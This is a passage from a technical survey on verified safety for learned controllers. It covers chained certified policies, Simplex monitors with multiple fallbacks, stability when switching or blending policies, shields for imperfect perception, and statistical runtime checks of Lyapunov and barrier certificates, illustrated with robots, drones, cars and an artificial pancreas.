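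Two works from autumn 2026 return to docking. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) covers all its starting states with one certificate. The certificate's value shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step, which limits the docking time. If the value has to fall from 100 to 0.01 and shrinks by 5 per cent a step, for example, the craft docks within 180 steps, whereas the certificates in the chain would allow millions. However, the model places no limit on the thrust, which makes docking much easier than with 1-newton thrusters, so the result doesn't show that a single certificate could replace the chain. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) uses the same 12-kilogram craft, but its policy is a standard linear controller with a neural network that adds a bounded correction.

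### Policies that succeed only with some probability

The docking model contains no randomness, so each policy in the chain is certain to reach its goal. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) shows how to chain policies that have probabilistic certificates, for systems with random disturbances.

Their certificate *V* must fall on average at each step until the system reaches the goal, whereas the probabilistic certificate described earlier only had to avoid rising on average. *V* is at most 1 at every starting state and at least λ at every unsafe state, so the chance of reaching an unsafe state before the goal is at most 1/λ. With λ = 100, the policy reaches the goal safely with probability at least 0.99.

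The bounds multiply along the chain. If three policies succeed with probabilities of at least 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95, the whole chain succeeds with a probability of at least

0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.92.

Each policy's bound holds from every state in its starting region. The next policy therefore has at least its stated chance of success wherever in its region the previous one stops, so multiplying the bounds remains valid.

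Long chains need very good bounds, however, because ten policies at 0.95 each guarantee only about 0.60. Žikelić and colleagues prove a tighter bound for each policy. The system can move only a limited distance in one step, so it needs at least *N* steps to get from a starting state to an unsafe one. If *V* shrinks on average by a factor γ at each step, the chance of failure is at most γ^*N*/λ rather than 1/λ. In their example, with λ = 100 and γ = 0.99, this lowers the bound on the chance of failure from 1 per cent to about 0.13 per cent. For a chain of ten such policies, the guaranteed chance of success rises from about 90 to nearly 99 per cent.

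The algorithm also chooses the route. It starts with a map of intermediate goals and the possible links between them. For each link, it trains a policy to have the highest success probability it can prove. For each intermediate goal, it keeps the highest product of these probabilities found so far along a route to that goal. If that product is below the probability required for the whole task, the algorithm ignores the links leading on from that goal, because multiplying by more probabilities cannot raise the product.

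One test used a simulated agent that has to cross a square of nine rooms, from one corner to the opposite corner, while random pushes disturb every step. A single policy trained for the whole trip sometimes hit a wall, and the method could not prove anything about it. The best chain had three policies, with proven success rates of 72.3, 61.5 and 74.5 per cent, which multiply to about 33 per cent for the whole trip. The simplest route, through the bottom right room, failed verification, so a designer who had chosen it by hand would have had no guarantee.

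A guarantee of 33 per cent is far too low for a safety argument, because it allows two failures in every three trips. But it is only a lower bound, and the plotted runs of the three policies never touched a wall. The gap between the proof and the observed behaviour is a weakness of the certificates rather than of the policies. The later paper *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) derives tighter bounds, partly by letting the certificate change over time.

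### Several fallbacks in one Simplex monitor

A Simplex monitor can also use several certified policies to let the unverified policy act more often. It can allow an action if any one of these fallback policies could recover afterwards.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor for a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. How far the robot can stray and still recover depends on how sharply the path bends, so a region valid for every bend is much smaller than one for the current bend.

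Before the robot runs, a program divides the possible bends into narrow ranges and calculates a separate certified region for each range and each fallback. The program splits the robot's states (distance from the path and heading) into cells and works out where the fallback could take the robot from each cell. A cell belongs to the region if the robot always stays within 1 metre of the path and ends up in a small zone around the path, where the fallback provably converges on the path whatever the bend. If a cell fails this check, the program splits it into smaller cells and checks those, up to a fixed depth.

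While the robot runs, the monitor does the following at each decision:

1. It predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to.
2. For each fallback, starting with the fastest to recover, it works out which bends the robot might meet before the recovery ends. It then intersects the regions for those bends, which leaves only the states that are safe for all of them.
3. If the predicted state is in this intersection for any fallback, the monitor allows the action and remembers that fallback.
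4. If the state isn't in the intersection for any of them, the remembered fallback takes over.

The induction behind Simplex still works, because the robot is always in the certified region of the fallback that the monitor remembers.

Suppose two fallbacks can recover from the following distances. (The numbers are invented, and they ignore the robot's heading.)

| Fallback | Straight path | Left bend | Either possible |
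|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| B | 0.4 m | 0.6 m | 0.4 m |

If an action would take the robot 0.55 metres off the path, the monitor allows it on a straight path, where fallback A can handle it, and on a left bend, where fallback B can. If the path ahead could be either, the monitor refuses the action because neither fallback can handle both. The monitor can choose the fallback but not the path, so one fallback has to cover every condition that is still possible.

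During a recovery, the monitor may also change to a faster fallback once the robot is in that fallback's region. It never changes back to a slower one, so the number of changes is limited. (The next section covers the return switch.)

### Simulation and hardware results

Jäger and colleagues used two versions of a standard path-following method as fallbacks, with target speeds of 1 and 1.5 metres per second. Calculating the regions took about 100 minutes per version on a laptop. They then made the unverified policy fail on purpose by reversing its steering for three seconds.

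In 1,000 simulated runs with each set-up, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from the path. These runs used the same equations of motion as the proofs. With both fallbacks, the monitor let the unverified policy drift 0.44 metres off the path on average before it intervened, compared with 0.41 for the slow fallback alone and 0.39 for the fast one. The gain is modest, and the comparison with the slow fallback isn't quite fair because the robot also drove more slowly in those runs.

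The guarantee failed in a more realistic simulator with wheel slip and noisy sensors. When the monitor predicted only one step (0.05 seconds) ahead, as the theory allows, the robot strayed up to 3.3 metres from the path. Predicting ten steps ahead kept it within the limit. The real robot behaved similarly on circular tracks. The table gives the largest distance from the path, in metres, on any of three circles.

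| Steps predicted | Slow fallback | Fast fallback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4 | 9.5 | 10.8 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| 15 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

At ten steps, each fallback alone kept the robot within 1 metre, but using both broke the limit in three of 43 interventions. Jäger and colleagues traced the violations to moments when the monitor switched to the fast fallback during a recovery. Fifteen steps were enough in every case.

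However, they found that number by experiment, and no proof supports it. The proofs cover a robot without wheel slip or delays, so on the real robot the certified regions are more like a well-designed starting point for tuning. Jäger and colleagues suggest adding slip, delays and acceleration limits to the model so that a proof could replace the tuning.

In the last test, the unverified policy was a neural network trained to imitate a human driver on an urban track. In three runs with twelve steps of prediction, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path, and the fallbacks intervened about once per run, for about a second at most.

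Over 81,749 decisions on the real robot, the monitor took 0.028 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.13 at most, out of the 50 available. Nearly all the computation goes into the regions, which the program calculates in advance.

### Learning when to switch

Certified regions may be impossible to calculate for a machine with dozens of state variables, such as a walking robot. The monitor can instead learn from examples when a handover is likely to succeed. In *Learning When to Switch* (2020), Tidd, Cosgun and colleagues trained separate policies for a simulated two-legged robot to walk, jump onto steps, cross gaps and climb stairs. For each policy they also trained a switch estimator, a neural network that estimates the chance of a successful handover to that policy from the robot's current state.

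To get the training data, they switched policies at random distances from an obstacle and recorded whether the robot got past it and took two more steps without falling. In use, the robot switches when the estimate reaches 0.85. They tested several switching rules on courses with seven obstacles, 2,500 times each:

| Switching rule | Courses completed |
|---|---|
| At a random moment | 10.1% |
| As soon as the robot detects the obstacle | 60.1% |
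| When the robot's weight is over its feet | 66.8% |
| Learned estimator | 71.4% |
| Learned estimator, policies without overlapping regions | 0.7% |

The last row is the strongest evidence for the idea behind sequential composition, that policies can be chained only if their regions overlap, even if nobody can calculate those regions. In the other tests, every policy learned to start from the same standing position, which gave the policies some states in common. The policies in the last row started their training in random positions. On their own, they were better than the others at gaps and stairs and worse at jumps, but they almost never completed a mixed course.

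The estimator has no certificate, and its threshold of 0.85 is not a proven success rate. If all seven obstacles were equally risky, completing 71.4 per cent of the courses would mean passing each obstacle about 95 per cent of the time. Probabilities multiply here too, but these come from tests and hold only for courses like those tested. A single policy trained on mixed courses did better, completing 90.2 per cent, but it has to practise on combinations of obstacles, and adding a new kind of obstacle takes about 34 hours of training rather than 20.

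### States that no certified region covers

In the first juggling experiment, the robot lost the ball if it strayed outside every region. For the second, Burridge and colleagues added "catchall" policies with larger regions, which they hadn't shown to be safe but which worked well in practice. They also reduced the region for catching, so that the robot attempted a catch only from better positions. It then succeeded in 57 of 60 trials. The catchalls were at the bottom of the list, so they acted only when no better-supported policy applied and couldn't weaken the safety argument for the states that the other policies covered.

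A region may also leave out a variable that affects success. When people threw the ball wildly, the robot succeeded in only 23 of 60 trials, mostly because the arm couldn't reach the ball in time. The regions described the position and speed of the ball but not those of the arm, so a state could look safe even when the paddle was too far away.

Mandal and colleagues' rule has no policy for a spacecraft that starts outside the largest starting area. In their model, a craft that starts inside that area never needs such a policy, but a real craft might be pushed off course by something the model leaves out. The monitor could then look for any certificate whose value is still below its threshold, much as the juggling robot rechecks its list after a knock. The published rule doesn't include this step.

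In the chains of Žikelić and colleagues, if the system breaks a safety rule, the current policy keeps control indefinitely. This doesn't affect the proof, because the run already counts as a failure. A real robot that has just hit a wall would need a better response, such as stopping.

When a proposed action would take the robot outside every fallback's certified region, the monitor of Jäger and colleagues hands control to the last fallback that certified an action. As long as the model is right, the robot is still in that fallback's region. If wheel slip has already carried the robot out of every region, the same fallback takes over, but with no guarantee that it can recover.

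The walking robot has the least protection. If the estimate never reaches 0.85, the robot switches anyway when it is 1 centimetre from the obstacle.

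## Why switching between two safe policies can be unsafe

Two policies that each keep a system safe can push it past its limits when control alternates between them. Each policy may let the state move towards the limits before bringing it back, and badly timed handovers can add one such movement to the next. Designers can prevent this by using one certificate for all the policies, a condition at each handover, or a minimum time between handovers. All three methods assume that every policy has a certificate, so handing control back to an unverified policy needs a separate rule.

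### Two stable systems that are unstable together

Lecture slides from a course on switched systems, TU Delft's *Modeling & Control of Hybrid Systems*, contain a standard example with two state variables, here called *x* and *y*. The two systems can stand for one machine under two policies:

| | Rate of change of *x* | Rate of change of *y* |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | −*x* + 10*y* | −100*x* − *y* |
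| Policy B | −*x* + 100*y* | −10*x* − *y* |

Either policy alone brings the state to the goal, where *x* and *y* are both 0. The state circles the goal about five times a second and gets 18 per cent closer with each turn. Its path is about three times as tall as it is wide under A, and about three times as wide as it is tall under B.

Suppose *x* and *y* must both stay between −1 and 1, and the state starts at *x* = 0.1 and *y* = 0. Under A alone, the state never gets further than about 0.3 from the goal, and under B alone it never gets further than 0.1. The rule in the slides uses A while *x* and *y* have opposite signs and B while they have the same sign, so control changes hands every quarter turn:

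| Time | Policy since the last row | *x* | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | – | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.05 s | A | 0 | −0.30 |
| 0.10 s | B | −0.91 | 0 |
| 0.15 s | A | 0 | 2.7 |
| 0.20 s | B | 8.2 | 0 |

The state breaks the limit within 0.15 seconds, and its distance from the goal grows 82-fold with every full turn. The rule switches to each policy just as that policy's path is about to swing outwards, and switches away before the path comes back in. If A and B are swapped in the rule, the distance shrinks to less than a hundredth of its previous value with every turn, far faster than under either policy alone.

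Checking certified regions at each handover would have kept this system within its limits. A's certified region could be the ellipse 10*x*² + *y*² ≤ 1, and B's the ellipse *x*² + 10*y*² ≤ 1, which both fit inside the permitted square. At 0.10 seconds the state is outside A's ellipse, so a monitor that checked A's region would leave B in control. However, the check doesn't guarantee progress, because the state could still circle inside the two ellipses forever without settling at the goal.

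### One Lyapunov function for all the policies

The strongest remedy is a common Lyapunov function, a single measure of distance from the goal that decreases under every policy. A handover doesn't change the state, so it can't raise this measure, and the system settles no matter how often the policies switch. According to TU Delft, the converse also holds, so any set of policies that is stable under every pattern of switching has a common Lyapunov function, but A and B don't have one.

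Finding a shared function can still be hard. Engineers usually look for a quadratic one, such as the *V* for the weight on a spring, but the slides include two systems that are stable under any switching and share no such quadratic function.

Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, use this remedy for a simulated four-rotor drone. They built a library of 81 controller settings that differ in how strongly the drone corrects its errors, and found one quadratic function whose value decreases under every setting. A neural network then chooses a setting every 0.1 seconds. The network is unverified, but it can only choose among settings that are safe to use in any order, so it needs no monitor or fallback, even while it is learning.

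The drone had to fly to a point and hover there. In 40 new test scenarios, the network's choices reduced the average hovering error by about 19 per cent compared with keeping the middle setting throughout. When the network had to hold each setting for at least 0.2 seconds instead of 0.1, it switched 46 per cent less often and still reduced the error by about 17 per cent. With a minimum of 0.5 seconds, most of the improvement disappeared. The safety proof doesn't require a minimum holding time, so designers can choose one purely for performance.

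Tsai and colleagues also trained a network on a second library of 81 settings. Each setting is stable alone, but their program found no common quadratic function for them. This network was also safe in every normal test. With a sensor delay of 60 milliseconds, the drone whose library had a common function stayed safe in every run, while the other stayed safe in only 2 per cent. At 100 milliseconds, neither was safe. The proof doesn't cover delays, and the second library also contains more extreme settings, which may explain its failures just as well as the lack of a common function does.

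### Separate functions with a condition at each switch

If no common function is available, each policy can have its own. Branicky (1993), in *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems*, proved that the system stays near the goal if, whenever a policy takes over, its function is lower than when that policy last gave up control.

The example with A and B violates this condition by a wide margin. A's function, 10*x*² + *y*², is about 0.09 when control passes from A to B at 0.05 seconds, and 8.2 when control returns to A at 0.10 seconds. In between, B lowered its own function but raised A's 90-fold.

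The method requires designers to know where or when switches can happen, so they can check the condition in advance. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) trains neural networks to serve as the separate functions. One test used two stable systems that become unstable when switching is unrestricted. When switches could happen only inside two small squares, the training produced functions that showed the combination to be stable. This case was easy because, after a switch in one square, the state never gets far enough out to reach the other, so the system can switch only once.

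### A minimum time between switches

The third remedy is to switch slowly. *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, 2007) states that switching among stable systems is always stable if enough time passes between switches. Engineers call this minimum time the dwell time.

Under either A or B, the distance from the goal after *t* seconds is at most √10 · e^(−*t*) times what it was at the handover. This factor drops below 1 after 1.15 seconds, or nearly six turns. Any dwell time longer than that is sufficient, because every handover then happens closer to the goal than the one before. Just after a handover, the state can still swing out to about three times its distance at the handover, so the designer has to leave room for that inside the safety limits.

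The path-following robot had this kind of waiting time, since its fallback had to stay in control for 12.45 seconds. The drawback is that the slower policy keeps control even if the danger passes sooner. In a Simplex architecture, the waiting time can apply only to the fallback, because the monitor must be able to take control from the unverified policy at any moment.

### Handing control back to an unverified policy

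None of these proofs covers an unverified policy, which has no Lyapunov function. The Simplex rule doesn't need one, and it keeps the system safe however often control switches. But it doesn't prevent rapid switching or determine when the unverified policy should get control back.

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched monitors, which return control as soon as the condition that triggered them has passed, from latched ones, which keep the fallback in control until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed time, a particular state or a human operator's decision. Auto GCAS is latched, but only until the aircraft is clear of the ground. The original Simplex was latched too. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that once its monitor had rejected an action, the unverified policy stayed off until a person turned it back on.

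In the earlier example of a car driving at a wall, the fallback stopped the car 0.25 metres short. An unlatched monitor would then allow another half-second of full acceleration, because the car could still stop just in time. The car would brake again and touch the wall at zero speed. This breaks no rule, but a latched monitor would have kept the car stopped 0.25 metres away.

An unlatched monitor can also chatter, passing control rapidly back and forth at the boundary. If the unverified policy keeps steering towards the boundary, the fallback moves the system slightly inwards, the monitor returns control, and the cycle repeats. A monitor that decides every 0.05 seconds could switch to the fallback ten times a second. Hobbs and colleagues list worn actuators, interrupted on-board equipment and uncomfortable passengers among the consequences. They recommend safety filters as one way to avoid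 chattering, because a filter's corrections vary smoothly. Jäger and colleagues object that filters can chatter too, when small fluctuations near the boundary repeatedly turn the safety condition on and off.

A simpler solution is hysteresis, which uses a different threshold for switching in each direction. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 works this way. With a single threshold at 20, it would keep turning the heating on and off.

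Jäger and colleagues apply this idea to their delivery robot. Their monitor returns control when

*V* ≤ α · *c*,

where *V* is the fallback's Lyapunov function, *V* ≤ *c* describes an ellipse inside the certified region, and α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.8, the state has to be within about 89 per cent of the distance from the centre of the ellipse to its edge. They argue that any switching is stable inside the ellipse, so the fallback doesn't need a fixed waiting time.

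That argument is weaker than it looks because *V* was verified only for the fallback, not for the neural network that gets control back. *V* was checked on every bend in the path, which makes it a common Lyapunov function for the bends, but the network may still steer straight out of the ellipse. Safety after the return therefore still depends on the monitor's check of each proposed action. In practice, the ellipse helps by ensuring that the robot is well away from the boundary when the network takes over.

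In simulations with α at 0.8, 0.9 and 1, the value of α did not systematically affect how closely the robot followed the path. Jäger and colleagues leave open whether the extra margin is necessary, since their large certified region may prevent chattering by itself.

### Retraining the policy before it returns

If the unverified policy returns unchanged, it may make the same mistake again. Phan and colleagues designed Neural Simplex to correct the policy, a neural network, while the fallback is in control:

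1. At each step, the network proposes an action, but the system carries out the fallback's action instead.
2. A simulator works out where the network's action would have led one step later.
3. If that state is outside the fallback's certified region, the action gets a large penalty. Otherwise, it gets a reward for performance.
4. A reinforcement-learning program updates the network with these results.
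5. When the return condition holds, the updated network takes over.

The monitor can decide when to return control to the network in two ways. It can simulate the network for several steps and return control if it would not have to intervene during that time, or it can wait until the system is far enough from the switching boundary. Neither choice affects safety, because the monitor still checks every action after the return.

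The network isn't trained on the fallback's actions, because it would learn to imitate a policy that is safe but performs poorly. A test with an inverted pendulum also showed that replacing bad actions isn't enough. In all 1,000 test runs, networks trained only on safe replacement actions proposed an action that the monitor would have to reject, while networks penalised for their own bad proposals did so in none.

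The main example is a simulated rover that drives to a target among 12 obstacles. At the rover's top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the monitor intervenes when the nearest obstacle is less than 0.41 metres away, and it returns control only at 0.81 metres. The 0.4-metre gap is the distance the rover covers in five steps at top speed. If the fallback only stopped the rover, it might never get far enough from the obstacle for the monitor to return control. The fallback therefore brakes, turns to a random safe direction and drives off.

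The monitor intervened in 456 of 10,000 runs, and the fallback was in control for 70,974 steps in all, with one update to the network per step. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the monitor from 1,000 starting points:

| Result | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Proposed an action that the monitor would reject | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

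Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates, which concentrated on situations the rover got into. The obstacles were the same in training and testing, so the figures don't show how well the improvement would carry over to a new place. The monitor is still needed because eight cases remain.

The other large study simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Blood glucose should stay between 4 and 11 millimoles per litre. An excessive dose can't be reversed, so the fallback can only turn the pump off. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network. The monitor had to intervene in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In a separate test without the monitor, all 1,000 runs with the original network reached a state where the fallback could not have prevented dangerously low glucose,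 and none with the retrained network did.

The monitor in this study protects only against glucose that is too low. Turning off the pump can't bring down glucose that is too high, so the system relies on the network's training to stay below the upper limit. The simulated patient is also a simple linear model, and the study tested the network on the same model it learned from.

### Blending two policies

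Instead of switching, a system can mix the two policies' actions:

*u* = (1 − σ) · *u*₁ + σ · *u*₂,

where *u*₁ is the unverified policy's action, *u*₂ is the fallback's, and the weight σ rises from 0 to 1 as the system approaches the edge of its safe region. There is no sudden handover, so the machine moves more smoothly. But the fallback's certificate applies to its own actions, and the system now carries out actions that neither policy chose. If an obstacle is straight ahead and one policy steers left while the other steers right, an equal mixture drives into it.

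Mixing two policies can make a system unstable even when both are certified. Suppose that under policy P, *x* changes at the rate −*x* + 10*y* and *y* at the rate −*y*, while under policy Q, *x* changes at the rate −*x* and *y* at the rate −*y* + 10*x*. Each policy alone brings the system to the goal, but under an equal mixture *x* changes at the rate −*x* + 5*y* and *y* at the rate −*y* + 5*x*. If *x* and *y* start equal, both grow about 55-fold in one second.

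TU Delft shows that a system which alternates quickly between two policies, with equal time for each, behaves almost like their average. Switching rapidly between P and Q would therefore be unstable, as their average is. The average of A and B is stable, so alternating between them fast enough is safe, although switching every quarter turn is not.

If two policies share a smooth Lyapunov function, every mixture of them also lowers it, so blending is as stable as switching. An unverified policy comes with no such function. Jäger and colleagues add that the mixture can settle at a point that is neither policy's target, or that the two actions can cancel each other out. To rule out both problems everywhere, designers may have to give the fallback a large share of the mixture well before this is necessary, and so lose much of the performance they wanted from the unverified policy.

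## How the system knows which situation it is in

The Simplex proof assumes that the monitor correctly measures the current state and correctly predicts the next one. If the readings place the system inside the certified region when it is outside, the monitor lets the action through, and the certificate gives no protection even though it is valid. The same thing happens if the model used for prediction is wrong, as it was when the delivery robot's wheels slipped.

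Engineers handle uncertainty about the current situation in three main ways. They can require the certificate to hold in every state consistent with the sensor readings, test during operation whether the certificate's conditions still hold, or set the switching threshold based on measured errors.

### The car with inaccurate readings

In the car-and-wall example, the monitor allowed the first acceleration because the predicted state, *x* = −6.375 and *v* = 3.5, had *h* = 0.5. Suppose the prediction may be wrong by up to 0.5 metres and 0.2 metres per second. In the worst case, the car would be at *x* = −5.875 with a speed of 3.7, and

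*h* = 2 × 5.875 − 3.7² ≈ −1.9.

The car would then need about 6.8 metres to stop but would have less than 5.9, so the monitor has to block the acceleration. Braking is still safe. If the current reading has the same possible errors, the car may really be 7.5 metres from the wall at a speed of 3.2, and full braking would stop it about 2.4 metres short.

With these errors, the monitor can allow an action only if the predicted *h* is at least 1.04 + 0.4*v*, a threshold of 2.44 at a speed of 3.5. The margin grows with speed because *h* depends on the square of the speed.

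Adding a safety margin works when measurement errors have a known limit, as they may for a speedometer. The errors of a neural network that reads camera images have no such limit. The network may locate a wall to within centimetres in 99 images and miss it completely in the hundredth, and a margin large enough to cover a missed wall would never let the car move.

### Shields for misread states

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, replace the fixed error limit with probabilities of misreading each state. They assume that the model of the system's motion is exact and that only the perception is uncertain. Their shield works as follows:

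1. From labelled examples, a program counts how often the perception network gives each reading in each true state. It turns every frequency into a confidence interval.
2. While the system runs, the shield keeps a set of beliefs. A belief assigns a probability to each state the system might be in. After each action and reading, the shield updates the whole set with Bayes' rule, allowing for every misreading probability within the intervals.
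3. For each action, the shield calculates the probability that an ordinary shield with perfect sensors would allow it, and takes the lowest value over all the beliefs.
4. It allows the action if this value is at least a threshold β.

Their worked example has two states. Before the reading, the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then gives a reading that occurs with a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. In the least favourable case, the new probability of state 1 is

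(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

and in the most favourable case it is about 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield allows it with β = 0.5 and blocks it with β = 0.6, although the true probability may well be above 0.6.

The exact set of beliefs soon becomes too complicated to calculate, so the shield uses a simpler set that contains it. The shield can then block some safe actions, but it still blocks every action that the exact set would rule out.

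Scarbro and Mangal tested the shield in simulation with policies trained by reinforcement learning. In TaxiNet, an aircraft follows a runway's centreline, with misreading rates taken from a real vision network. In Obstacle, a robot crosses a 49-square grid but receives only three different readings. The table gives the results of 200 runs with each shield's threshold set for the fewest failures. A run is stuck if the shield blocks every action.

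| What the shield considers | TaxiNet: failed | TaxiNet: stuck | Obstacle: failed | Obstacle: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current reading only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1–2% | 98–99% |
| One belief, from best estimates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52% |
| All beliefs that fit the readings | 25.5% | 21.5% | 6% | 80% |

Taking all the beliefs into account reduced failures in both tasks, but in Obstacle it also reduced the share of runs that finished safely from 32 to 14 per cent. In TaxiNet, a quarter of the runs still failed, so no threshold for this shield made up for such ambiguous perception. In a third task, where a cart balances a pole, each reading almost identifies the state, and 97 to 99 per cent of runs finished safely with every shield that could be run. The full method was too slow for that task and for a larger one with 344 states.

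The proof gives a weak guarantee for long runs because the risk accumulates. With β = 0.95, the guaranteed chance of completing the 20 steps of a TaxiNet run without a failure is only 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. In practice, 66 per cent or more of runs at that threshold had no failure. The guarantee also depends on the true misreading rates lying within the intervals, and fog that was absent from the labelled examples could push the rates outside them.

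### Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex

The monitor can also have its own, simpler perception. Perception Simplex does this for cars whose neural network may miss an obstacle. Its safety layer uses a laser scanner and a geometric detection algorithm with no learned parts. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at distance *x* that is at least *kx* + *b* tall, where *k* and *b* depend on the scanner and the algorithm. With invented values of *k* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.2 metres, it would always detect a one-metre obstacle up to 40 metres away. The car is then safe at any speed from which it can stop within that distance. If the network misses an obstacle that the safety layer detects, the safety layer stops the car.

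The geometric method detects obstacles but not whether they matter, so the car may stop for one in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the safety layer use the lane markings detected by the network to decide which obstacles matter. Safety standards normally forbid a verified component to rely on unverified information. Bansal and colleagues argue that an exception is acceptable if the information comes from a function that neither feeds into obstacle detection nor depends on it. If only obstacle detection fails, the lane markings are still correct and the original guarantee holds. They rule out information from earlier processing steps that obstacle detection uses, because one fault there could disable both the network's detector and the safety layer.

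In simulation, the driving network was made to ignore a parked obstacle, with ten runs per setting. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the unprotected car hit it every time, while cars with Perception Simplex or Synergistic Simplex always stopped in time. When the obstacle was close by in the next lane, no car crashed, but the car with Perception Simplex finished only one route in ten. The car with Synergistic Simplex finished seven in ten because it usually came off the throttle instead of braking to a halt.

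The safety layer can also pass information to the planner. In a test in another simulator, it sent the planner the location of the missed obstacle, and the car changed lane in time and finished its route in 29 of 39 runs.

The guarantee covers only stationary obstacles and working sensors, and it assumes correct lane markings, which is the most doubtful assumption. The proof defines independence by how information flows between functions, but lane detection and obstacle detection use the same sensor data, so glare could affect both. Bansal and colleagues calculate that if both fail, and each fault has an even chance of passing to the next component, the probability of a dangerous action is 50 per cent with Perception Simplex, 62.5 per cent with Synergistic Simplex and 75 per cent with no safety layer. They say neither design's guarantee covers this case.

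### Checking a certificate just ahead of the system

Even with perfect sensors, a neural certificate may fail to meet its required conditions in some states, and checking every state beforehand may take too long. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) check only the states the system could reach soon.

At each step, the monitor calculates a region containing every state the system could reach within a chosen time, given the limits on its commands. If the region contains no unsafe state, the monitor does nothing more. Otherwise it finds a place between the current state and the unsafe one on the edge of the certificate's safe set, where the barrier function is zero. It checks the barrier conditions in the small piece of the state space around that place, then in the neighbouring pieces. These checks are quick because the network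 follows a single linear formula within each piece. If a check fails, a fail-safe takes over.

The monitor has to check far enough ahead to leave time for the fail-safe. If it reads the state every 0.1 seconds and the fail-safe needs 2 seconds, it must check 2.2 seconds ahead and finish each check within 0.1 seconds.

Henzinger and colleagues tested this on one satellite approaching another, a system with six state variables. A full check beforehand of a certificate network with eight layers of 16 neurons had not finished after two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when it looked 20 seconds ahead. It found violations of that certificate in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 164 when it looked 20 seconds ahead.

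A longer forecast covers more states, including many that the satellite would never visit, so it also causes more unnecessary interventions. The 164 runs were therefore not necessarily all heading for danger. But a short forecast may leave too little time for the fail-safe if the satellite is already near the edge. The monitor predicts with the same model that the certificate relies on, so it can't detect when that model is wrong.

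### Betting against a certificate

A monitor can detect a wrong model by comparing the certificate with what the system actually does. This is simple when the system has no randomness, because one forbidden rise in a Lyapunov function proves a violation. A probabilistic certificate only has to fall, or avoid rising, on average, so a single rise may be due to chance.

Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, solve this with a betting game. The monitor starts with an imaginary fortune of 1 and bets at each step that the certificate's value will change less favourably than the certificate allows. The fortune is then multiplied by

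1 + λ*W*,

where λ is the stake, between 0 and 1, and *W* is a score of at least −1 that is positive when the bet wins. As long as the certificate's condition holds, *W* is zero or negative on average, so no betting strategy can expect to make money. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that the fortune ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The monitor raises an alarm at 20, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent however long the system runs.

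In one of their examples, a robot moves towards a target in steps of 0.01. In the model, it slips backwards by the same distance a quarter of the time. The certificate is its distance from the target, which falls by 0.005 per step on average. A slip scores ¾ and a forward step scores −¼. With a stake of ½, a slip multiplies the fortune by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875, so the average multiplier is exactly 1 at the expected rate of slipping.

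Suppose the robot meets a slope that the model left out and slips half the time. The robot makes no progress on average, and the fortune typically grows by about 10 per cent per step, reaching 20 after roughly 32 steps.

Real violations may be much smaller, or happen only in some places, so Giacobbe and colleagues also tested a strategy that bases its stake mainly on earlier results in nearby states. The table gives the number of alarms in 50 simulated runs, each of which violated the certificate's condition somewhere.

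| Change to the system | Alarms, all past results equal | Alarms, nearby results count more | Median delay of the second strategy, in observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building loses 8% of its heating | 0 | 50 | 3,043 |
| Building loses 12% of its heating | 0 | 50 | 732 |
| Water tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Water tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 0 | 34 | 28,507 |
| Linear controller, commands 5% too weak | 19 | 16 | – |
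| Linear controller, commands 20% too weak | 50 | 50 | 2,264 |

In the building and the tanks, the condition failed in some states but held on average along each run, so the first strategy detected nothing there. The bound on detection time explains the long delays, because a violation half as large can take four times as many observations to detect.

At 20 observations a second, 732 observations take about 37 seconds. That is far too slow to prevent a collision, but it could be soon enough to withdraw a certificate that no longer applies to the machine.

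Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, developed a similar test for learned barrier functions. It needs only the observed states, not a model of the system. Designers can make the test less likely to raise an alarm early in a run, which preserves its limit on false alarms, or quicker to raise alarms, which generally weakens that limit. The researchers stress that an alarm means the data no longer support the certificate, not that the system is about to enter an unsafe state.

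The monitor was also tried on a robot policy that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. When an alarm triggered a prepared intervention, fewer runs became unsafe. The barrier function and the monitor together took 0.43 milliseconds per step.

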